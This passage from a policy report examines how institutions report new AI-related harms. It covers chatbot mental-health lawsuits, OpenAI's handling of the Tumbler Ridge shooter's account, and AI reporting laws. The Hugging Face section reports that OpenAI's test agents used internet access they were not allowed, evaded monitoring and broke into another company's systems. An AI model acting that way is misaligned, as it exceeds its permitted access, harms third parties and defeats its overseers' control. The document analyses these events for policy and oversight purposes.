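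| Outsiders alert the authorities before the institution does | Parents went to the police in Issaquah | The institution reports first |
| Early counts mislead | Most of the "AI" reports to NCMEC in early 2025 were Amazon's scans of training data | The first figures hold up |
| Legislators create crimes before duties to report | Washington and Pennsylvania both did | A reporting duty comes first |

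Anyone writing down these predictions in December 2026 already knows roughly how the later events went, which makes this a weaker test than a forecast from 2023 would have been. The later events also became well known because something went wrong, so they are biased in the same way as the school cases.

### Chatbots and mental-health crises

Much of what the public knows about chatbot-related crises comes from lawsuits. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a suit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bonta felt "encouraged" afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

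Other states were quicker to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in what its attorney general called the first such case led by a state (Fortune, 2026). At least eight states were suing by November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

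Florida's suit over ChatGPT relies on legal grounds that are older than chatbots: deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint describes ChatGPT as a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data, which frames an emotional harm as one that consumer law can address.

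Clinicians and schools also had older categories they could use. A psychiatrist can diagnose psychosis, and a hospital can record self-harm, whether or not a chatbot played any part. A school counsellor who learns that a pupil is suicidal can follow the usual procedure. Staff would normally mention the chatbot only in free-text notes, and only if somebody had asked about it. The missing category therefore probably delays help less here than it did for fake nudes, where staff were unsure whom to call. It is a bigger problem later, when a researcher wants to know how many of last year's patients had been talking to a chatbot.

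Companies such as OpenAI can search their users' chats for signs of a crisis, but they usually can't tell what happened to a user who stops chatting. A hospital that treats the user knows the outcome but may never see the chat. Nobody routinely combines the two records, so neither gives a good count of serious harm.

A "chatbot involved" checkbox on hospital forms would be less useful than it seems, because staff could tick it both for a man whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged and for one who was already delusional and had only described his beliefs to it. NCMEC's "Generative AI" checkbox similarly mixed different kinds of events. It is also harder to establish that a chatbot caused a mental-health crisis than that an AI tool made a fake nude, because the person might have fallen ill anyway.

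### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Later that month it emerged that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The fullest official description is a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, automated software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account. When considering whether to tell the police, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

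OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. A person can be a credible danger long before an attack is imminent. If OpenAI's description of the chats is accurate, the reviewers may have applied the standard correctly and still not called the police.

About a dozen employees reportedly reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This comes from Wall Street Journal reporting as summarised by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, and no court or inquiry has confirmed it. If it is true, the reviewers readily recognised a possible danger, but the company's rule required more than that before contacting police.

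In Issaquah, an administrator asked what she was supposed to report. OpenAI, by contrast, had a category for dangerous users, trained reviewers and a written standard. Yet the RCMP confirmed that the company contacted them only after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers look at 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year and that ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company might refer 50 accounts to the police, including two of the ten, while under a looser rule it might refer 2,000, including eight. The looser rule would prevent more attacks if the police could act on the referrals, but they would have to find eight dangerous people among 2,000, and the company would have reported 1,992 customers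 who would not have attacked anyone.

OpenAI loosened its rule for referring accounts to police. O'Leary wrote that reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental-health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name.

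O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so at least some of the new criteria may have existed before the shooting. The letter does not mention anyone applying them to accounts reviewers had already closed. New rules normally apply only to new cases, but when a threat builds slowly, the important case may be an old one.

Another company, Roblox, had different information about the attacker. She had used its software to make a game about shooting people in a mall, and the game had only seven visits. Roblox removed her account the day after the attack, according to Reuters reporters Cheng and Jones. Neither company would have had an obvious reason to ask the other about her.

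British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI's decision not to share what it knew had "resulted in the devastation" he saw in the town, CP24 (2026) reported. No one can show this, because even with a referral, officers might have visited her, found no crime and left. But without one, they had no chance to decide whether to act, and OpenAI's reviewers could see only what she typed.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

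In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The dates below come mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published.

| Date in 2026 | What people at the two companies did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using internet access it was not supposed to have |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI responders to a test of the agents. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
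| 5–7 July | After a second alert, responders took a compromised internal system offline and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing then resumed |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice of the attack, without knowing who was behind it, and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
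| 19–20 July | A third alert led OpenAI to compare notes with Hugging Face and recognise its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack |

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders treated what they found as a software security problem. They closed the gaps, reported the flaw and let the tests continue. Leaders in charge of incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' communicating with each other. Because the responders put the problem in a familiar category, they made a sensible repair that left the cause in place, like a principal who treats fake nudes as a phone problem and confiscates the phone.

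OpenAI concedes in the report that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in.

The call on 17 July was odd because OpenAI asked its question as a possible victim. Nothing suggests bad faith, since its staff made the connection three days later and told Hugging Face the same day. A company that had never caused such an incident would naturally think first about its own data.

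Hugging Face also met an obstacle that resembles a school's suspicion of the girl who complains. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that when the company tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff switched to a model they could run themselves. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later gave the company access to its models without the restrictive filters.

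### A reporting law that did not apply

California already had a law for this kind of event. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written by two lawyers, explains why the law may not have required anyone to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.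 Arnold and Llerena think the break-in might meet some of these conditions but probably not the one about catastrophe.

Reporters and lawyers disagree about whether the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes such tests as expressly excluded. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. An engineer on call would be unlikely to settle a question that people who had studied the law disagreed about.

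The official form adds to the problem because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a report to include "the reasons the incident qualifies". A developer has to classify an event before reporting it. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection, arguing that nobody can know whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk to the public until somebody has gathered the information a report is supposed to provide. Issaquah's school procedure was better in this respect because staff were told to report a suspicion without verifying it first.

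Members of the public may also use the form, so Hugging Face could in theory have reported the attack. But until 20 July, it did not know that a developer covered by the law was involved.

The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow wording, and its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about ordinary break-ins, since reports of them would soon bury reports of unusual incidents, but it is less convincing for an incident that OpenAI itself called "unprecedented". OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

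State officials could still act without a report. Bonta opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and no court has ruled on the case. The suit's two main claims, according to Boone, are that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. His position is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

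Because public nuisance is defined by harm, Bonta could use it to bring a case that the state's specialised AI law did not cover, much as older offences had helped prosecutors in Lancaster. But a lawsuit comes months later, and the next company can't learn from it whom to call on the first day.

### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Chatbot crises | Tumbler Ridge | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
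| The first body thinks it is someone else's job | Unclear | Partly right | Partly right |
| Staff use the nearest familiar rule | Right | Right | Right |
| They use it against the victim | No known case | Wrong | Partly right, through software |
| Outsiders alert the authorities first | Mostly right | Wrong | Right |
| Early counts mislead | No good count to test | Partly right | Right |
| Crimes come before duties to report | Wrong so far | Undecided | Wrong |

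People applied familiar rules in all three cases, but this was the safest prediction, because lawyers have to sue under existing laws and a company's reviewers naturally start with its terms of service. The more interesting claim, that staff use a familiar rule against the victim, has little support outside schools. A school has authority over both the girl who complains and the boy she accuses, but OpenAI had none over Hugging Face or the people of Tumbler Ridge.

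OpenAI, the first to hear of the harm, also behaved better than predicted. It accepted that violent users and misbehaving agents were its responsibility, banned the account and repaired the system. But it fell short when it then decided that what remained did not justify telling the police or stopping a test.

No outsider raised the alarm before Tumbler Ridge because, as far as the public record shows, nobody outside OpenAI had read the chats. A parent in Issaquah could bypass the school, but only an employee could have bypassed OpenAI, and that would have meant defying the company.

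The early figures for the break-in changed. The first statement from OpenAI (2026) named one company that the agents had broken into. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. Mission Local reports that Reuters later connected OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary.

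The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also wrongly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had explained on 28 July that the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The mistake matters because a rule about released models would not have covered this one.

The prediction about crimes and reporting duties failed most clearly. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. Legislators had acted on experts' warnings about a harm that had not yet occurred, whereas the school laws followed complaints from families who wanted someone held responsible for a particular picture. Eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind an earlier, stronger California bill "hypothetical", and the governor vetoed that bill. Its sponsor, Senator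 Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered this incident. Legislators were therefore able to create a reporting duty before the first serious incident, but they had to guess and were wrong about what that incident would look like.

Canada may yet follow the school pattern. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Strickland reported in July that the province was also planning legal action over the failure to notify police (*B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). But OpenAI changed its own referral rule first. If Parliament eventually makes it a crime not to report a threat, it will create the offence and the duty at the same time, and the prediction's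 distinction between them won't apply.

### Where the analogy breaks

A girl who sees a fake nude of herself knows that she is the victim, even if she cannot prove who made it. Hugging Face could likewise recognise an attack on its own systems. But there may be no victim to complain when an AI agent misbehaves only inside its developer's network, and if a user describes violent plans to a chatbot, the possible victims do not know about the conversation.

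The wrongdoer differs too. Every school case began with a person, usually a boy whom someone could interview, discipline or charge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had been behind the Hugging Face break-in, officials would probably see a violation of the main US computer crime law and, in time, bring an indictment. But the break-in involved OpenAI's agents, and nobody had decided to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, The Record reported. Offences that depend on a person's intent fit such an event badly, however broadly legislators word them.

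The people who first notice the harm have also changed. Teachers and parents usually heard about fake nudes before any company did, but employees of a San Francisco company were the first to worry about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats. Better training for local schools and police could not have uncovered those chats.

The more people who witness a harm, the more likely it is that someone reports it. If 20 pupils see a picture and each has a 10 per cent chance of telling an adult, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A developer that is the only witness would have to be 88 per cent likely to speak up to match them. The pupils' decisions aren't fully independent, since a group can agree to keep quiet, as the boys at Radnor reportedly tried to, although any one of them can break that agreement.

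Most of what the public knows about escaped agents has come from developers. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents after reviewing its records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. OpenAI did let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had seen irregular activity in May.

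Disclosure can also count against the company that makes it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's publications about agents that evaded its monitoring. That is a reasonable use of public evidence, but another developer might conclude that silence is safer. Schools are also tempted to stay silent, although a girl's parents can call the police themselves. In Canada, OpenAI is contesting a privacy regulator's order to produce documents about Tumbler Ridge, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a Canadian Press report. A regulator can make such an order after eight deaths, but it may not know to ask for documents about an incident that harmed no one outside the company.

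### Ordinary failures

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it has much to do with AI. Busy people have always underestimated warnings. Therapists and teachers struggled to decide when to report a threat long before chatbots existed, and security teams dismiss alerts every day because most of them are harmless. On this view, the predictions describe how overworked offices handle any complaint, whether or not it involves AI.

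The sceptic is probably right about much of the record. Nothing about the alert of 27 June suggests that OpenAI needed a new concept to stop the test. Responders had already traced the activity to the test and could have halted it as a precaution. If it was a mistake to require an imminent threat before acting, that is also an old kind of mistake.

Two cases, however, suggest that the rules themselves, and not only inattention, were a problem. California's emergency office concluded that the break-in fell outside its reporting law, and more diligence could not have changed that. The law's wording was at fault, as it was with Ofcom and the standalone version of Grok. OpenAI says that a change in its criteria would reverse its decision on the Tumbler Ridge attacker, based on the same chats. But that is a company's statement about a hypothetical case, and after the shooting OpenAI had every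 reason to say that it had fixed the problem.

Both examples show that a badly drawn category can stop a warning even when staff are paying attention. That could happen with any new technology, so neither example proves that AI is special. The record seems more useful for predicting how institutions will treat something unfamiliar than for predicting anything about AI systems. The lack of independent witnesses is the part most specific to AI, and it is also the part on which the image cases provide the least guidance.

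If these were ordinary failures, OpenAI's security staff should have been about as slow to escalate signs of a human intruder as they were with the company's own agents. OpenAI presumably has the records to make this comparison, which would help settle the argument. METR and Redwood Research, the outsiders best placed to ask, had agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem.

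## Reporting systems for harms that have no name yet

California already required developers to report certain AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state's emergency office decided the break-in was not one of them. Designers of reporting systems risk this outcome because they have to choose categories before they know what people will need to report.

### Boxes and free text

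When schools report incidents on a form with fixed categories, such as "bullying", "fighting" or "vandalism", officials can quickly count the reports and see which kind is growing. But a school with a new kind of incident has to tick the nearest box or "other". A blank space lets a counsellor write that boys are passing round fake nudes of classmates without knowing an official term for it. These entries are slower to count, though, because another counsellor might describe the same thing as "edited photos" or "Snapchat drama".

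Categories also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anyone using that list now would have to put most incidents under "other". Officials could keep revising it, but each revision would make new figures harder to compare with old ones. The paper describes this as an unsolved problem.

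Privacy is another argument for fixed categories. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a good number of cases. Very narrow categories can make people identifiable, and an office that withholds small counts to prevent this may hide a rare harm altogether.

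New harms are usually rare at first. Suppose a national body publishes a figure only when a category contains at least ten reports, and each of 50 states receives six reports of a new harm. If the body applies its rule to each state separately, it will publish none of the 300 reports. If it adds the states together first, it will publish the total. It could also keep the written accounts for its own staff and publish only the counts, which would preserve the detail and protect most of the privacy.

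### Making room for the unexpected

One remedy is to base reporting requirements on how severe the outcome was instead of what kind of event caused it. A duty to report any death or serious injury covers harms that nobody predicted. It works less well when harm builds slowly or has not yet been confirmed. Staff who read the tip about fake nudes at Lancaster Country Day School could not have known how many victims detectives would identify. For severe cases, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) suggests a short report soon after discovery, which the organisation can amend after investigating.

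Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries and found that thresholds that are vague or have loopholes help companies avoid reporting. When rules were unclear about which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or gave regulators confusing answers. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

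An "other" box helps only if someone reads what people write in it. This can take less than two working weeks a year. If an office gets 10,000 reports a year and 4 per cent are "other", reading those 400 at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. The reader also needs authority to act, for example by opening a provisional category after five similar reports.

Each checkbox on a reporting form needs a definition precise enough that people tick it for the same reason. The CyberTipline's "Generative AI" checkbox lacked one. If staff keep the original descriptions of incidents, they can recode old reports when definitions change. They can also sort one year's reports under both the old and new definitions to estimate how much of an apparent rise comes from the new definitions.

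Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, offer earlier warning. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. An office that receives reports only of major harm therefore misses most of the incidents it could learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses involving AI.

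Reports also have to reach the right office, and people tend to complain to the business they dealt with. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and a government agency 10 per cent of the time. Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

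The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each one to the agency responsible, so callers don't need to know which agency that is. Forwarded reports can get lost, as may have happened to the Lancaster tip. Whoever forwards a report should keep the case open until a named person confirms that they have taken it on.

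### A lung injury without a code

In July 2019, doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin told the state health department about several teenagers with badly damaged lungs. The patients had all been vaping, and no infection explained their illness. The illness had no diagnosis code, so hospital records would have listed such patients under pneumonia and various other lung conditions.

Before the illness had a code, state health departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote a working case definition that required vaping in the 90 days before symptoms began, abnormal lung scans, and no infection or other likely cause. Doctors across the country could then check their patients against it. By February 2020 the CDC had counted about 2,800 patients who had been hospitalized or died, including 68 deaths. Laboratories had also found a likely cause, vitamin E acetate,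 an additive in some cannabis vaping products.

The World Health Organization reserves a few codes in its International Classification of Diseases for new illnesses of uncertain cause. It gave one to vaping-related disorders and the next in the series to COVID-19. US hospitals could not use the vaping code until April 2020, months after the vaping outbreak had peaked.

The provisional code made later cases easier to count, but officials could study the outbreak while it was happening because they had a working definition. Schools could have used a similar definition in autumn 2023, such as "a nude or sexual picture of a pupil that someone says is fake, seen or reported in the past 90 days". They could then have recorded cases without first deciding whether the picture was child abuse material, bullying or misuse of a phone.

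The definition was useful because doctors already had somewhere to send reports. They routinely report unusual clusters of illness to health departments, which employ investigators, and those investigators could test patients' lung fluid. A school counsellor who notices a new harm has no equivalent office to report it to. If the evidence is in an AI company's records, an outside investigator may also be unable to get it.

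### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from events that may break no rule and hurt nobody. Since 1975, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports, according to Wei and Heim. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe events in their own words, and experienced analysts read the reports, so the system can pick up hazards that nobody had listed in advance.

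The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, gave NASA the job of running the reporting system, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design, which helped people trust it.

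The Federal Railroad Administration later set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent operator and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener. The companies compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details. General-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any industry, so regulators have no single group of workers like pilots to recruit. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has very few unions. Regulators who work closely with AI companies could also end up serving the companies' interests.

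Protection from punishment is more appropriate for some reporters than for others. The aviation reporting system excludes accidents and crimes from its protection. An engineer who gave an AI agent too much access by mistake is in a similar position to a pilot who misheard an instruction, but a boy who made fake nudes is not. A school that ignored a complaint for six months should not be able to avoid a lawsuit by filing a report.

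Wei and Heim think that learning from mistakes and holding people responsible may need separate systems, since someone who fears a fine is unlikely to volunteer information. European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, treats honest reporters leniently and requires names to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests something similar for AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. This is easier to justify than protecting companies that disclose actual harm, because a near miss has no victim whose claim the protection might weaken.

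### Who has to report an AI incident

The US state laws are aimed at a few large developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
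- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely

The emergency office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. All frontier developers must report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to. From 2027, another state department must review some of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident". The law therefore doesn't require anyone to check regularly whether the list of reportable events is incomplete.

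New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition of an incident. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. As in California, a report must explain why the incident qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

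The EU's AI Act sets a broader condition for reporting. Article 73 will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. When the European Commission published a draft reporting template in September 2025, it expected this duty to begin in August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). An amendment has since delayed it. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

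The amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Its list of delays does not mention Article 73, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, so it is presumably delayed in practice too.

Separate EU rules for the most advanced general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks.

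Two other systems accept reports about almost any kind of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a form that governments can adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible questions to 29, seven of them mandatory. Many of the multiple-choice questions include an "other (specify)" option. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects alleged harms and near harms, mostly from news reports, and people review each one before adding it. The database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its entries.

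| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must, and the public may | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers must, and the public may | The same as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
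| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
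| OECD framework | Anyone, if a government or the OECD adopts the form for public use | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | None | Whoever adopts the form |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | None | The database's editors |

### One tip and one break-in

One good test of these reporting systems is the anonymous Lancaster tip of November 2023, about a pupil rumoured to have AI-made nudes of other students. The second event is imaginary but resembles the Hugging Face break-in. AI agents that a developer is testing internally break into another firm's servers and copy passwords, but nobody is hurt. The table treats every system as if it were already in force and covered the place where each event happened.

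| System | The school tip | The agents' break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Nobody has died or been injured, and a nudify app probably doesn't use a frontier model | Probably not, unless the agents deceived their developer and made a catastrophe more likely |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. Nudify apps are not on the list of high-risk uses | No. The Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market |
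| EU code of practice | Only if a signatory learned that its own model had made the pictures | Probably, if the developer had signed and the code covers the unreleased model |
| OECD framework | Possibly, but not from the anonymous tip alone | Yes, if somebody who knows about it fills in the form |
| AI Incident Database | Probably only after press coverage | Probably, once it became public |

None of the six would have required anyone to record the tip when it arrived. Fake nudes could arguably meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because they may seriously harm a girl's mental health. But the duty to report depends on the kind of AI system involved, and the Act's high-risk list includes AI that schools use to admit or grade pupils but not apps that pupils use against each other.

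The OECD framework fits the tip much better. It lists psychological and reputational harm, has an option for children as the people affected, and doesn't require the name of the AI system. But it requires supporting material and information about the person reporting. An anonymous pupil may not want to give an email address, and the obvious supporting material is a sexual picture of a child, which nobody should upload. A school could solve both problems by submitting the report itself and attaching a written summary.

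The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so a lack of proof would not have kept the Lancaster tip out. But its entry on Westfield High School reproduces an Ars Technica story. If the database had also relied on the press for Lancaster, it could not have recorded the tip until long after the school received it.

Pennsylvania's Safe2Say tip line recorded the tip, and the state's new reporting law will probably send similar ones to the ChildLine hotline from early 2027. Neither system was designed to collect reports of AI incidents. Adding a well-defined question about AI to an existing hotline's form would probably catch more cases of people harming each other with AI than relying on schools to find a separate AI database.

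That approach would not work for the break-in, because no older hotline exists for a company whose own agents have attacked someone. Of the systems that put any duty on developers, only the EU code names this type of event. The code lists cyberattacks with their own deadline, so a company would have only a weak argument that the break-in was not a "serious incident". That argument would rest on the AI Act's definition of the term, which the code borrows and which requires serious harm.

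New York's shorter deadline makes no difference if the law doesn't apply. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, California would probably treat it as a loss of control causing death and require a report within 15 days. The EU code would allow ten days to report the death, or two if the shutdown had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Rules based on severity therefore work better for fatal incidents than for earlier, less harmful ones whose reporting might have prevented the deaths.

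Even a complete form might not show why the agents acted as they did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that investigators need. Only the developer is likely to have the logs. The OECD form does record the system's level of autonomy and whether several AI systems interacted, which would help someone find similar cases.

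### What more reporting would cost

Broader rules would bring in many reports that nobody can use. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If the ratio were similar for AI, an office that received 100 reports of harm a year could also receive 30,000 reports of near misses. It would need far more staff or have to examine only a sample, which might leave out an important report. An office could reasonably require reports of severe events, accept voluntary reports of near misses, and read the unusual ones first.

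Privacy matters most when the victim is a child. Classmates may be able to identify her from the name of the school, the month and the words "AI-made nudes". A national office that studies trends does not need her name, her picture or the accused boy's name. It could publish figures for a whole state or country while the school or police kept the details needed to help her. An investigator would still need a way to contact the school, because an anonymous report can otherwise be impossible to check.

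Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. In California, the public can't obtain incident reports through a records request, but SB 53 does not guarantee that a report won't be used against the developer that filed it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may also share reports with other agencies. Under the EU code, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which offers some reassurance but less protection than the FAA's restriction on using reports for punishment. Schools face similar risks, since a report shows when staff knew about the problem.

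Immunity would be wrong for schools, because families may need that evidence. A narrower rule could protect teachers from punishment for mistaken reports made in good faith, while leaving the school responsible for what it did next. There is some evidence that requiring reports can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to tell state attorneys general about data breaches reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent.

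Small institutions have the least time to report harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that mandatory reporting usually applies to businesses, while reporting by users and the public is voluntary. The EU code also allows lighter duties for small companies. A school already has to deal with parents, police and child-protection staff on the day it discovers fake nudes. If it also has to choose between "contributing factor" and "overreliance and intentional misuse", two of the OECD form's options for describing AI's role, it will probably put off the form or never send it.

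Leaving the classification to the office that receives the report would be fairer. A school secretary could answer five questions in a few minutes: what happened, who might be hurt, how badly, whether it is still going on, and whom the school has already told. Trained staff could then choose the category, remove names, forward the report and call back if something was unclear. This shifts work to the receiving office, which would need enough staff to do it. The vaping investigation depended on the same arrangement, since the doctors in Wisconsin reported sick teenagers and let health officials work out what to call the illness.
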